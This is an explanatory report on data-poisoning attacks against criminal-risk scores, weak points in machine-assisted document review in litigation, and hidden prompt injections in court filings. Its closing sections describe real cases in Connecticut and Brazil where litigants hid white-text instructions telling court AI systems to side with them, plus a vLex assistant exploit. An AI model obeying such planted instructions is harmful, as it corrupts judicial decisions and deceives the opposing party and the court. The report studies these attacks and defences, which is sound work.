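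Solans and colleagues also ran an older attack designed only to reduce accuracy, and it hardly changed the gap between groups. Mehrabi and colleagues found the same when the groups were divided by gender. An auditor who checks only overall accuracy could therefore miss an attack on one group, and would also need to compare error rates by group. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest an unusual motive for such an attack, which is to discredit a government agency's tool by making it look discriminatory.

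Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) give the clearest figures in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*. They trained models on about 2,100 records of Black and white defendants, then added poisoned records equal to 10% of that number. Some models were trained under a fairness rule that limited the error gap. This gap is the larger of two differences in error rates between Black and white defendants, one among people who reoffended and one among people who did not. The table shows results on new, unpoisoned cases when the attacker could choose real records and flip their outcomes.

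| Fairness rule in training | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, poisoned | Error gap, clean data | Error gap, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 84.8% | 21 points | 28 points |
| Gap of at most 10 points | 94.0% | 77.6% | 11 points | 28 points |
| Gap of at most 1 point | 93.5% | 71.0% | 6 points | 39 points |
| No gap | 87.4% | 70.1% | 7 points | 55 points |

Under the attack, the models with the strictest fairness rules ended up the least fair. The attacker added about 210 poisoned records in total, most of them to the smallest subgroup, people from the smaller racial group with the outcome that was rarer in that group. This subgroup had only about 150 clean records, so the poisoned ones could outnumber them. The poisoned records had little effect on a model without a fairness rule, but a model with one had to match error rates across the groups with those records included,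 and it did so by getting more cases wrong in the larger group.

When Chang and colleagues allowed the attacker only to choose which real records to add, the strictest model still fell to 71.6% accuracy, with a gap of 53 points. A biased selection of true records can do nearly as much harm as false ones, and checking each record against the court file would not reveal it.

But the figures come from unusually tidy data. A model trained on all the records reached only 66.6% accuracy, so the researchers kept the 60% that were easiest to predict and let the attacker draw on the rest. Many of the records available for poisoning therefore described real people with surprising outcomes, whom an ordinary training set would have included from the start. Adding such records at random did little harm to the model without a fairness rule, so the attacker's choice of records clearly matters. The effect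 could still be much larger or smaller on a full set of records.

The newest of these experiments needs far more poisoned data. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, divided the data by gender and tried to make the model predict one outcome for men and the other for women. Their program repeatedly trains a substitute model, finds people whose predictions do not fit this pattern, and adds copies of their records with outcomes that do. Chan and Tong describe the poison as a small fraction of the data, but their main table gives results for as many poisoned records as clean ones. At that level, logistic regression, a standard method for risk scores, lost 28 percentage points of accuracy and its error gap grew by 77 points. Any routine accuracy check would reveal a loss of that size.

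The experiment is more useful as evidence about decision trees, which classify people through a series of yes-or-no questions. Solans and colleagues had found trees less affected than logistic regression, but they had designed their attack against logistic regression and then tried it on trees. Chan and Tong's method does not depend on the model's formula, and it reduced a decision tree's accuracy by 31 points and widened its gap by 78. The earlier result was probably due more to the choice of attack than to any resistance in the trees.

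### Proof by majority vote

Robustness certificates can cover training data as well as inputs. For poisoning, the stated limit is usually a number of training records.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a scheme that produces such certificates by voting. Suppose the developers split their training data into 51 fixed parts and train a separate model on each. For one defendant, 35 models vote "low risk" and 16 vote "high risk", so the tool reports low risk.

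An attacker who adds or deletes one record affects only one part, and so changes at most one vote. Nine such records could at worst change the result to 26 to 25, which is still low risk, but a tenth could make it 25 to 26. The certificate therefore covers nine added or deleted records. In general, with an odd number of models and two possible answers, it covers the largest whole number of records below half the winning margin. The margin here is 19, and half of that is 9.5.

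The tenth record might well have no effect. To succeed, the attacker would have to flip ten different models with one record each. The proof assumes that this is always possible, so it holds regardless of the attacker's skill or what the records contain.

The limit depends on how the scheme assigns records to parts. The rule must use only the record itself, because if developers dealt the records out in order, deleting one near the top would shift all the later ones into different parts. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes the usual rule, which calculates the part from a person's facts and outcome together. Under that rule, a relabelled record may move to another part, which affects two votes. The same 35-to-16 result is then safe against only four relabelled records, since five could change ten votes. If the rule used only the person's facts, a relabelled record would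 stay in the same part and the limit would return to nine.

Splitting about 4,600 records among 51 models would also leave each model with only about 90 people to learn from, so each would probably predict less well than one model trained on all the records. The strength of the guarantee varies greatly with the task. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of their test images of handwritten digits against more than 500 added images, but on a harder collection of colour photographs they could certify at least half against only nine.

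In practice, voting can also stop attacks that the proof doesn't cover. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the idea to language models and reports that it cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

### People without a certificate

In *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) certify an ordinary decision tree without splitting it into voters. They check whether a person would get the same prediction from every tree the developers could have trained if a few records had been different. Training all those trees is impossible, because there are more than 10²³ ways to flip ten labels in a set of 1,000, so their program works with ranges instead.

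Suppose a tree sends a defendant to a branch with 20 past cases, 13 of which ended in a new arrest. Because that share is 65%, the tree predicts reoffending. If up to two of the labels could be wrong, the true share lies between 55% and 75%, and the prediction stays the same. With three possible errors, the share could be as low as 50%, so the program can no longer guarantee the prediction. The program must also check whether the errors would have changed the question used to split the cases. It certifies the prediction only if every plausible question leads to the same result.

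The researchers applied this to a decision tree with a single split, trained on 4,629 of the Broward records. The tree was right about 64% of the time.

| Share of training labels that may be wrong | Approximate number of records | People with a certificate | People without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 71.5% | 28.5% |
| 0.2% | 9 | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| 0.4% | 19 | 20.6% | 79.4% |
| 1% | 46 | 3.0% | 97.0% |

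If 1% of the training labels could be wrong, the method can certify almost no one's prediction as unaffected. People without a certificate are not necessarily at risk, because the method's ranges are cautious and may include combinations of errors that could never occur together. To see how many predictions could actually change, Meyer and colleagues tried 10,000 random sets of wrong labels on 100 people. At the 1% level, they found a set that changed the prediction for 15 of them. For roughly four in five people, the researchers had neither proof that the prediction would stay the same nor an example of it changing.

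The certificates were also distributed unevenly. With 0.4% of labels in doubt, 50.4% of white women and 38.8% of white men received one, but no Black people did. When 3% of labels could be wrong, the random search changed predictions for half of the Black women and 37% of the Black men, compared with 29% of the white women and 27% of the white men. Meyer and colleagues trace at least part of the difference to the data, in which the tree's question separated reoffenders from others more cleanly among white women than among Black people. The same number of clerical errors could therefore affect Black defendants more often, even if the errors were random.

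### Who could change the records

These experiments assume that the attacker has access to the training data. Chang and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an attacker to invent whole personal histories, so their attacker can influence only which records enter the training set and how people label them. In criminal justice, a police officer who records arrests, a clerk who enters court results or a contractor who merges databases might have such influence. The developer probably has the most, because it decides which years and cases to include, and an outsider would struggle to tell a dishonest choice from a practical one.

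A defendant can usually affect only his own record, one among thousands. An intruder could alter many more, but would have to do it before training and guess which records the developers will use. One per cent of the Broward training data is only 46 records, and a clerk with permission to edit them could probably change that many without attracting attention. In a dataset of 50,000 records, one per cent would be 500.

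The attacker's opportunity also depends on how often the developers retrain the model. Once they have fitted a formula, changes to the old records don't affect it unless they retrain it, so yearly retraining gives the attacker a new chance each year. Bose and Lessard (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, point out that most certificates assume an attacker who changes the data once, before training begins. An attacker who can watch the model learn and adjust the poisoned data may do considerably more damage. The paper is about systems that learn from user feedback, but a risk score retrained on each year's arrests would have a similar weakness.

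Accidental errors can corrupt training data without an attacker having access to it, and for public agencies they may be the better reason to want certificates. A certificate against five wrong labels also covers honest mistakes, and some Dutch judgments are known to carry the wrong name. Using the attack experiments to estimate the effect of ordinary errors would exaggerate the danger. When Chang and colleagues added records with randomly flipped labels, again equal to 10% of the clean data, the model without a fairness rule was still 94% accurate. Random mistakes tend to cancel out on average, although they may still change the result for a person near the decision boundary.

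### Whether simple models are easier to check

Simple models seem easier to certify. With 0.1% of labels in doubt, Meyer and colleagues certified 71.5% of people for a tree one question deep, 51.5% for two questions and 34.0% for three. Each further question divides the records into smaller groups, and the proof has to allow for the possibility that all the errors fall into the same small group. Having few inputs also helps, because it limits the questions the program can use.

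In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) write the attacker's changes, every step of training and the final test as one large optimisation problem. Solving it finds the most damaging attack within a set limit and proves that no other attack within that limit is worse. So far this works only for small linear models, which multiply each fact about a person by a weight and add the results. The proof holds only for one starting point for training and one order of the records.

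A model that is easy for a lawyer to read can still be hard to analyse. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023) notes that calculating the exact effect of wrong labels is possible for linear regression but impractical even for decision trees. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) examines the smallest number of training labels that someone would have to change to flip one person's result. It proves that finding this number is NP-complete even for linear models, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The researchers' program therefore calculates a lower and an upper bound. In one test with images of handwritten digits, changing two labels out of thousands was enough to make a linear model classify a 0 as a 4.

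Gupta and colleagues suggest using such results to contest decisions. A defence lawyer could ask which few training labels would have to change to move a client to a lower risk band, and then check whether any of those labels are wrong. This seems one of the more practical ideas in the field, though the lawyer would need access to other people's criminal records, which a court might refuse. The method also counts a set of changes as sufficient if any linear model could fit the changed labels and give the desired result, even if the developers' own training would have produced a different model.

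### Errors that every record shares

All these methods assume that most of the training data are right. Meyer and colleagues let the user state which records may be wrong, and the results vary greatly with that choice. They first supposed that some Black people's records wrongly showed reoffending, as might happen where police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely. When up to 1.1% of the data could contain such errors, 32.9% of white people still received a certificate and no Black people did. When they instead supposed that some white people's records wrongly showed no reoffending, the gap nearly disappeared, and Black men received certificates more often than any other group. An auditor cannot tell from the records alone which assumption is closer to the truth.

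Even these versions limit the number of wrong records. Errors in how officials measure reoffending have no such limit, because an arrest is only a rough sign of a crime, and police miss many offences and sometimes arrest innocent people. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) recounts criticism that the Broward outcomes do not properly measure what researchers use them for, and that there is no reliable record of the truth to correct them with. A poisoning experiment cannot reveal this problem, because it treats the original records as clean and measures the damage against them.

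A certificate can make such an error look safe. If police arrest people in one district for conduct that they ignore elsewhere, all 51 models in the voting scheme may learn to treat living there as a sign of high risk. They would then vote 51 to 0 to rate a defendant from that district high risk, and the scheme would certify that adding or deleting up to 25 training records could not change the result.

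## Worst-case analysis of document review in litigation

In document review, one side's lawyers already have access to the training data, whereas someone attacking a risk score would have to gain it. In a process called discovery, each party to a United States lawsuit must hand over the relevant documents it holds before trial. The party that holds the documents also runs the software that selects which ones its opponent sees.

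In *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (2022), Guha, Henderson and Zambrano examined how a party could abuse the tools used to review documents in litigation. They borrowed a method from computer security, in which engineers look for the worst outcomes a system allows before anyone exploits them. Their analysis covers what abuse is possible, and they say there is too little data to tell how often it happens.

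### From seed set to validation sample

In technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers first label a batch of documents called the seed set. The software then scores every other document by how closely it resembles the ones they marked relevant.

Training then continues in rounds, in one of two ways. In simple active learning, the software selects documents, often those with the least certain classifications, lawyers label them, and the model retrains. Once it performs well enough, training stops and the model sorts the remaining documents. In continuous active learning, the software keeps returning the documents it ranks highest, and lawyers check each batch. They stop when few relevant documents appear, and assume the rest are irrelevant.

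Finally, lawyers label a random validation sample by hand and compare their labels with the software's results. They can calculate three figures:

- Recall = relevant documents found ÷ all relevant documents
- Precision = relevant documents found ÷ all documents the software marked relevant
- Elusion = relevant documents left behind ÷ all documents left behind

Parties commonly agree on a recall of 70% to 80%, because the federal rules require only a reasonable search. A search that meets the target can therefore miss 20% to 30% of the relevant documents, and the target does not restrict which ones.

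### Six weak points

Guha and colleagues illustrate the risks with a real patent dispute. Qualcomm sued Broadcom, which replied that Qualcomm had given up its patent rights by taking part in an industry standards group, the Joint Video Team (JVT). Qualcomm denied taking part, but at trial Broadcom revealed that Qualcomm had failed to hand over 21 emails from the group's mailing list. Qualcomm had not used machine learning in its search, so the researchers ask how it could have hidden the emails if it had used machine learning.

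A badly chosen seed set could cause the model to miss relevant emails without anyone intending it. If the lawyers' examples of irrelevant documents include messages from unrelated mailing lists, the model may learn to treat all mailing-list emails as irrelevant. A lawyer who understood the model could pick those examples on purpose. Choosing the seed set at random helps, but a client could still fill its archive with a thousand copies of every harmless mailing-list email. The signs of manipulation are an odd mix of documents in the seed set and many duplicates in the collection. Removing exact duplicates would leave near-copies, which also build up by accident. In Oracle's lawsuit against Google, automatic saving had left eight drafts of one sensitive email.

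The documents themselves can also mislead the model. An employee who expects a lawsuit could poison the training data by saving thousands of emails that mention the JVT list but are otherwise irrelevant. A few deliberate typing errors might hide a single email from a trained model, and poor scanning can do the same by accident, turning "JVT" into "IUT". Anyone who opens the files can see these errors, but some programming choices leave no trace in the documents. Developers often limit a model's vocabulary to about 20,000 common words and replace every other word with a marker for "unknown". If "JVT" is not in that vocabulary, the model never receives the word that matters most. An opponent would have to ask about the settings or test the model to discover this, and would struggle to prove bad intent because leaving out rare words is normal practice.

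Hidden stratification occurs when a model does badly on a subgroup but its overall results look good. For example, software that reads chest X-rays often failed on patients without a chest drain, apparently because it had learned to treat the drain as a sign of disease. In litigation, hidden stratification can occur when lawyers train one model to answer several requests. If one request covers 100,000 patent documents and another covers only the 21 JVT emails, the emails are about 0.02% of the relevant documents, and the model can miss them all and still score almost perfectly. Lawyers may combine requests to save money or to bury the smaller one. Either way, the sign is a large difference in results between topics. How often this happens is uncertain. In simulations from 2015, Gordon Cormack and Maura Grossman found that continuous active learning reached high recall on every part of a topic.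 Guha and colleagues cite this result but want tests on a wider range of data.

Another risk is stopping the review too early. Guha and colleagues hid the notes of a JVT meeting among 1,329 irrelevant emails and gave a simple model one other JVT document to learn from. The model misclassified the notes until about 400 more documents had been labelled, one at a time. Finding the notes by reading in random order would take about 665 documents on average, so the software may still have helped. But a party that stopped after 300 would have missed the only relevant document left. Lawyers also have an innocent reason to stop early, because review costs money. An opponent can check by asking for a fresh sample of the unread documents, drawn separately from each type.

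Overall figures can hide such failures even when the arithmetic is correct. When Epic Games sued Apple, it complained that 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple had produced were versions of one automatically generated email. Epic argued that counting them would let Apple report more than 75% recall while finding only 57% of the other relevant documents. Precision in a validation sample can also differ from precision in the documents the opponent receives. In a lawsuit over domestic air travel, validation estimated precision at 58%, but only 16.7% of the 3.5 million documents the plaintiffs received were relevant.

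The last weak point is that repeat players have an advantage. A company that is often sued accumulates labelled documents from earlier cases, and may learn from them that certain settings miss short chat messages. It could then choose those settings when the damaging evidence is in chat messages. Opponents who sue only once have no comparable documents to test settings on. The most realistic public test collection that Guha and colleagues could find dates from 2008 to 2010 and uses mock complaints and tobacco-company documents. Changing settings between cases without a good reason would be suspicious, but a new opponent may not know which settings the company used before.

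### A good average with a whole topic missing

Suppose a collection of 100,000 documents contains 1,000 relevant ones, 900 about topic A and 100 about topic B. The software finds 855 documents about A and none about B.

| Topic | Relevant documents | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| B | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Both | 1,000 | 855 | 85.5% |

The overall recall of 85.5% is better than most agreements require. Elusion looks even better. If the software leaves behind 99,000 documents, only 145 of them, or about 0.15%, are relevant. The parties can expose the problem by also calculating recall for each topic. If nobody knows in advance that topic B exists, a program can group similar documents and the parties can calculate recall for each group.

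This takes more work, because the lawyers need examples of topic B found independently of the software. A random sample of 5,000 documents would contain about five. That is too few to measure precisely what share the software finds, but if it missed all five, that would be a warning, because software that found 75% of the topic B documents would do so only about once in 1,000 samples. Guha and colleagues concede that recall by group may be impractical when relevant documents are very rare. An easier check is to collect some topic B documents through keyword searches or from witnesses and see whether the software found them.

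None of these calculations corrects for a lawyer's mistake about what is relevant. The lawyers who trained the software usually label the validation sample too. If they wrongly think topic B is irrelevant, its 100 documents drop out of the calculation and the reported recall rises to 95%.

### The check in *Winfield*

The plaintiffs in *Winfield v. City of New York* suspected this kind of mistake. They claimed that the city's preference for local residents in affordable-housing lotteries was racially discriminatory. After they complained that the search for documents was slow, the court told the city to use technology-assisted review. A technical error then let the plaintiffs read five documents that the city had withheld as irrelevant. They argued that lawyers who mislabelled documents like these had also trained the software badly.

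In *Winfield v. City of New York*, Magistrate Judge Katharine Parker (2017) examined the process privately, having the city describe its methods in papers that the plaintiffs could not see. The city had used a seed set of more than 7,200 documents, some chosen at random, and had completed five training rounds and a validation test. Parker considered 20 documents that the city had called irrelevant at some stage, and thought nearly all of them were at least arguably relevant. She decided that 20 mistakes among 100,000 reviewed documents were too few to cast doubt on the software.

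That comparison is weak, because nobody had searched all 100,000 documents for mistakes. The technical error revealed five of the 20, and the other 15 came from a check of only 80 documents that the city had withheld as privileged.

Parker nevertheless ordered the city to show the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts random samples of 300 and 100 documents it had marked irrelevant, each sample from a different group of officials. She kept the city's description of its methods confidential as protected legal work. She refused to make the city reveal the cutoff score the software used to separate relevant from irrelevant documents.

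A sample of 300 documents will usually reveal common mistakes but can easily miss rare ones. If none of the 300 is relevant, the plaintiffs can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the pile is relevant, but in a pile of 80,000 that could be 800 documents. If the pile contained 21 emails like Qualcomm's, the sample would have only about an 8% chance of including any of them.

### Better measurements or more disclosure

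Guha and colleagues conclude that abuse is possible but preventable. Courts already punish deliberate tampering, and one court sanctioned a party for altering a photograph. Attacks on the software may hide only part of the evidence, so the opponent can find the rest by questioning witnesses, as Broadcom did. The parties can block the easiest tricks in a protocol, a written agreement on how to search. The researchers worry more about conduct that the rules may not punish, such as stopping the review early, combining requests or reporting only overall recall.

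They would therefore have parties report recall by topic or group, and disclose technical choices such as the model's vocabulary. They prefer this to full transparency, in which both sides argue over every training document. Those arguments can cost more than the software saves, and may drive parties back to keyword searches or manual reading, which get less scrutiny. Troutman's *Retaining Control Over Use of Technology-Assisted Review* (2018), a law firm's article, objects that courts may intrude on discovery in the name of transparency, and treats the samples in *Winfield* as excessive.

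Other scholars want more outside control. David Engstrom and Jonah Gelbach worry that automated discovery could lead to more abuse than human review and be harder to supervise. Critics have proposed compulsory sharing of training material, third-party validation, and even taking responsibility for the search away from the party that holds the documents.

The critics have a strong point about labels. Measuring recall by topic reveals a missing topic only if the person labelling the sample recognises that topic as relevant, so someone outside the producing party needs to read at least some of the rejected documents. The US Justice Department's antitrust division already has this right under its model agreement. Guha and colleagues also suggest an independent expert who would examine the system and its data for the judge and keep the contents secret. Either arrangement would reveal much less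 than full disclosure of the process.

### When language models do the reading

In older forms of review, software usually ranked documents for lawyers to read. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case, *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, in which a language model made the final decisions. LinkedIn used a product called Relativity aiR to decide which documents were relevant, while people checked samples of its decisions. On 30 June 2026, a federal court in northern California refused to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates or other error rates. It held that the plaintiffs first had to identify a specific deficiency in what they had received.

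This is difficult for the plaintiffs because an elusion estimate is one of the few things that could show them what is missing. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the court called the product "a form of technology-assisted review", and advises companies to keep measuring recall, precision and elusion even if they don't have to disclose the results. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* points out that the ruling is not a binding precedent and depends on the facts of the case. Andrew Peck, the retired judge who approved technology-assisted review in *Da Silva Moore*, and a colleague describe it as the first federal decision to accept generative AI in this role.

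LinkedIn also used 25 search terms to reduce the collection before the model reviewed it. The court allowed this, partly because processing several terabytes of documents would be expensive and the plaintiffs had not argued that the terms were too narrow. But the recall rates of successive filters multiply. If the search terms catch 80% of the relevant documents and the model finds 90% of those, overall recall is 72%, but a validation sample taken only from the documents the model reviewed would still show 90%.

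Two days later, another judge in the same district ordered more disclosure in the Federal Trade Commission's case against Uber. According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), Uber's reviewers had marked only about 10% of documents as relevant. Uber said its search terms were broad, while the commission suspected that Uber's idea of relevance was too narrow. Judge Thomas Hixson wrote that "there is no real way to answer that question without data" and ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant in the seed set. Uber cited *Winfield* to argue that training documents were protected legal work, but Hixson noted that the court in that case had ordered the same kind of sample. He left the recall target at 75% because Uber's deadline was only 11 days away.

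Some parties have agreed to disclose far more. *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, by the discovery lawyer Twigger, describes an agreement that a court approved on 6 July 2026 in a copyright case against Cerebras Systems, a chip company. A party that uses AI to select documents must disclose the model's version and all its prompts, the written instructions that tell the model what to look for. The party must also report changes to the prompts within three business days, have people confirm decisions about privilege, and check for invented content. It can leave a proprietary prompt out of the general disclosure, but the opposing lawyers may still inspect it. Twigger says she would never have agreed to these terms, which go well beyond what the federal rules require. *Joint Progress Report* (2026), filed later in July in a different group of federal cases, lists a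 protocol for technology-assisted review among three that still have unresolved issues.

The Cerebras agreement also requires a sample of the rejected documents with a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. That takes about 2,400 documents, compared with 385 for the more usual margin of five points. The parties must discuss corrections if elusion exceeds 3%, but software that found nothing could stay under that limit. In the earlier example, it would leave 1,000 relevant documents among 100,000, an elusion of 1%. The agreement also requires the parties to report recall, which would reveal that failure. Twigger mentions no requirement to calculate recall separately for each topic.

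Language models change the weak points in document review. A model that needs no seed set can still miss topic B if the prompt describes relevance too narrowly. If the model reads every document it receives, there is no early stopping point, but search terms can still keep documents from reaching it. Relativity aiR writes an explanation of each decision and an argument against that decision. These could help an auditor investigate a missed document, although a model's explanation may not reflect what caused its decision. Berman and colleagues say it is still unclear whether courts will order parties to disclose prompts or these explanations.

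Published tests are encouraging, but they don't show whether the missed documents are concentrated in one topic. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, quotes a 2025 article that says early studies suggest generative AI can find over 95% of relevant documents. Three of the paper's five authors work for Relativity, which sells the review tool aiR. A tool that finds 95% of relevant documents could still find all 900 about topic A and miss half of the 100 about topic B.

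## Hidden instructions in court filings

A language model that sorts or summarises documents for a lawyer often reads text that the other side wrote. In 2026 judges in the United States and Brazil found filings in which litigants and lawyers had hidden instructions to AI systems, usually in white type on a white page. Because these were live cases, the incidents are good evidence of what people try, but much weaker evidence of whether it works.

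### Why a model may obey a document

Suppose a clerk asks an AI assistant to summarise a motion. The software combines the developer's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the text of the motion into one sequence of tokens, and anything in that sequence can influence the summary. Because the model is trained to follow instructions, if the motion contains an instruction to favour the plaintiff, the model has to infer from context that this instruction is only part of the text to summarise.

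Developers mark where each part of the input begins and train models to give documents less authority than users. These measures help, but they rely on learned behavior that can fail. In *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, Bush and Gray (2026) warn that models have no dependable internal barrier to stop them from treating a document's text as instructions.

Hidden instructions are harder to distinguish from ordinary text in legal documents, which are full of legitimate requests. A motion is a request to the court, and a contract may include an instruction to disregard earlier drafts. A filter that flagged every command would flag nearly every filing. A model summarizing these documents has to include the requests in its summary without carrying them out.

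Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) mentions informal tests by lawyers in which some models quickly flagged the hidden text and others did not. *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (Lee and Wood, 2026) describes a successful attack in a December 2025 test. Researchers at PromptArmor, a security company, hid text in a document that made Vincent, the assistant on the legal research platform vLex, display content they had chosen. vLex later fixed the flaw.

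An instruction in plain black type could affect a model in the same way. Hiding it just makes people less likely to notice it.

### The text layer and the page image

A PDF page is essentially a list of commands, each of which draws characters at a given position and in a given font, size and colour. A viewer follows these commands to display the page. White characters on a white page look like a gap to the reader, but they are still in the file.

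Software can read such a page in two ways. A parser extracts the characters in the file's text layer, usually regardless of their colour. Optical character recognition (OCR) searches an image of the page for shapes that resemble letters.

Lawyers and vendors disagree about whether OCR reads white text. The law firm Harris Beach Murtha writes in its alert *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) that both parsers and OCR pick up every character, whatever its colour or size. Bush and Gray also treat hidden text as visible to OCR. But Thomson Reuters says in *When a filing says one thing to the judge* that its legal assistant, CoCounsel, puts imported Word and PDF documents through OCR and therefore never receives text that a human could not see.

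Thomson Reuters is right about white text on a white background, because in a picture of the page the letters are exactly the same colour as the paper and OCR has nothing to recognise. The law firm's description is correct only for parsers. The confusion may come from scanned documents, where the scanner has already run OCR and stored the results as an invisible text layer. A program that copies this layer is parsing, even if it labels the result "OCR text" in its menu. Some programs also run OCR only when a file has no text layer, so they would send a filing with white text straight to the parser.

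The company's claim is too broad because it may not hold for other kinds of hidden text. Three-point type is about 12 pixels high in a 300-dpi image. OCR software may be able to read some of it if it is black, while a person would probably take it for a smudged line. Pale grey text can also be too faint for a hurried reader to notice but dark enough for a program to read. Thomson Reuters is describing its own product and gives no test results, so a buyer would want to test several sizes and shades.

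Another drawback of OCR as a defence is that it discards the evidence. If the tool never receives the white text, it cannot warn anyone that an opponent put it there. Bush and Gray recommend comparing the rendered page with the extracted text. If the page image contains 300 words and the text layer contains 360, someone should check the extra 60. They may be harmless, because scans and accessibility features add hidden text, and a badly redacted document keeps words under its black bars. Bush and Gray also suggest flattening the PDF. This removes hidden text only if it turns the pages into pictures. In many programs, "flattening" means merging form fields into the page, which leaves white text in place.

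### The white gaps in Connecticut

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in October 2025, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. He asked for a default, which is a ruling against a party that has failed to respond properly, and a clerk refused. On 24 July 2026 he filed another motion for default. He included instructions in tiny white type at the top and end of the motion, telling any AI model reading it to agree with him and help undo the clerk's refusal. A second filing that day contained a shorter version of the instructions.

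Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white gaps while reviewing the filings on paper, according to Harris Beach Murtha. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* credits someone working for the court with the discovery. Either way, a person found the hidden text without a detection program.

On 31 July Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. Elliott then hid more text, including jokes and a link to a SpongeBob video. The link and one of the jokes arrived on the morning of the hearing. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the decision of 6 August at length. Elliott told the judge that he had been auditing the court's AI as a "dutiful citizen". He said that some orders contained only the word "DENIED" and that he wanted to know whether anyone had read his filings, but Spader did not believe his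 explanation.

Elliott later defended the audit in an email to 404 Media, arguing that it had only two possible outcomes. If the court had no AI system, nobody would ever find the text, and if it had one, the system's response would confirm that it had processed the document. But the test could not have reliably shown whether the court used AI. A model might have read the instruction and ignored it, and the resulting denial would have looked the same as one from a judge who used no AI. If a model had followed the instruction, Elliott could have mistaken the favorable ruling for a judge's honest opinion. He was also wrong that nobody would find the text if the court had no AI system, since it had none and a person found the text anyway.

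Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, so the instruction affected no ruling. Spader still sanctioned Elliott for the attempt, comparing it to a private communication with the court that the other side could neither see nor answer. The state's new AI rule requires people to verify an AI tool's output but does not cover tampering with its input, so he relied mainly on the duty of candour and the court's inherent powers. The case continues, but Elliott must now file everything on paper and in person.

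That sanction suits the method he used, because printers don't print white text, so a later scan can't pick it up. Elliott said that pale grey text could survive printing and scanning, and he is probably right.

404 Media uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide. ChatGPT ruled against Elliott, and when the journalists asked about a prompt injection, it replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. This is mildly reassuring, but it was a single trial, and a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong. Submitting the motion many times with the hidden text and many times without it, then comparing the rulings, would be more informative. ChatGPT also mentioned the hidden text only after the journalists asked, so a lawyer who requested only a summary might never have learned about it.

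### The Brazilian cases

Brazilian courts had been dealing with the same trick for months. On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, fined two lawyers for putting a command to the court's AI in white text in their client's initial petition. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, an article for the Mato Grosso bar association, calls the ruling the first public precedent in Brazil for punishing this conduct. Alcântara (2026), in *Prompt injection em documentos judiciais*, dates it to 13 May. The Tom's Hardware article *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*, published on 1 November, is about the same case.

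The court's own software, Galileu, flagged the text. Marques describes Galileu in *Prompt injection* as a generative tool that helps judges and staff throughout Brazil's labour courts draft rulings. According to Lee and Wood, Galileu stopped the passage before the model processed it. That makes Parauapebas the clearest example of a technical defence working in a court that uses AI.

Two cases in the state of Minas Gerais came to light the same month, both in lawsuits against banks. In Ibirité, a lawyer hid instructions in the page footers of an appeal. According to Ferraz (2026), in *Prompt injection no TJMG*, the lawyer wanted AI summaries to favour his client and to describe the earlier judgment, which had dismissed the claim as too late, as technically mistaken. When the bank's lawyers discovered the text, he called it a technical error and withdrew the appeal. The judge rejected this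 explanation, fined him and referred him to the bar and the police. In Belo Horizonte, another judge found white text with instructions for an AI system to grant free legal aid and urgent relief and to summon the defendant. He imposed cumulative fines and referred the matter to the bar.

In São Paulo, a lawyer's 2025 petition against a bank contained the same three requests in hidden text, which the state court did not identify until May 2026. Tavares (2026), in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA*, reports that the court found the text through supervised use of its own AI tools. On 19 May the judge ordered the lawyer to explain, and his firm replied that many people worked on its filings and that it was investigating. The similarity to the Belo Horizonte text suggests that lawyers were copying a common source, though two people seeking the same routine orders might also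 have written similar text.

The Supreme Federal Court, Brazil's highest, encountered its first case of hidden instructions in September. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado*, reports that the court's technology office alerted Justice Cristiano Zanin to two identical hidden passages in a filing about a civil service appointment. The passages totaled more than 400 words and set out arguments for the appeal as well as the result the lawyer wanted. The lawyer admitted hiding them, said that his client had not known, and said he had acted out of distress that lower courts had not examined his point. Zanin and Justice Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine him.

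Moraes fined a different lawyer on 1 October. Pontes (2026), in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, reports that the lawyer represents a defendant in the cases over the attack on government buildings in Brasília on 8 January 2023. Both Pontes and Maia (2026), in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*, put the fine at R$5,000. On 3 November, RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026) described a fine at the same court for an instruction written in small letters. This may be one of the two fines already described or a third.

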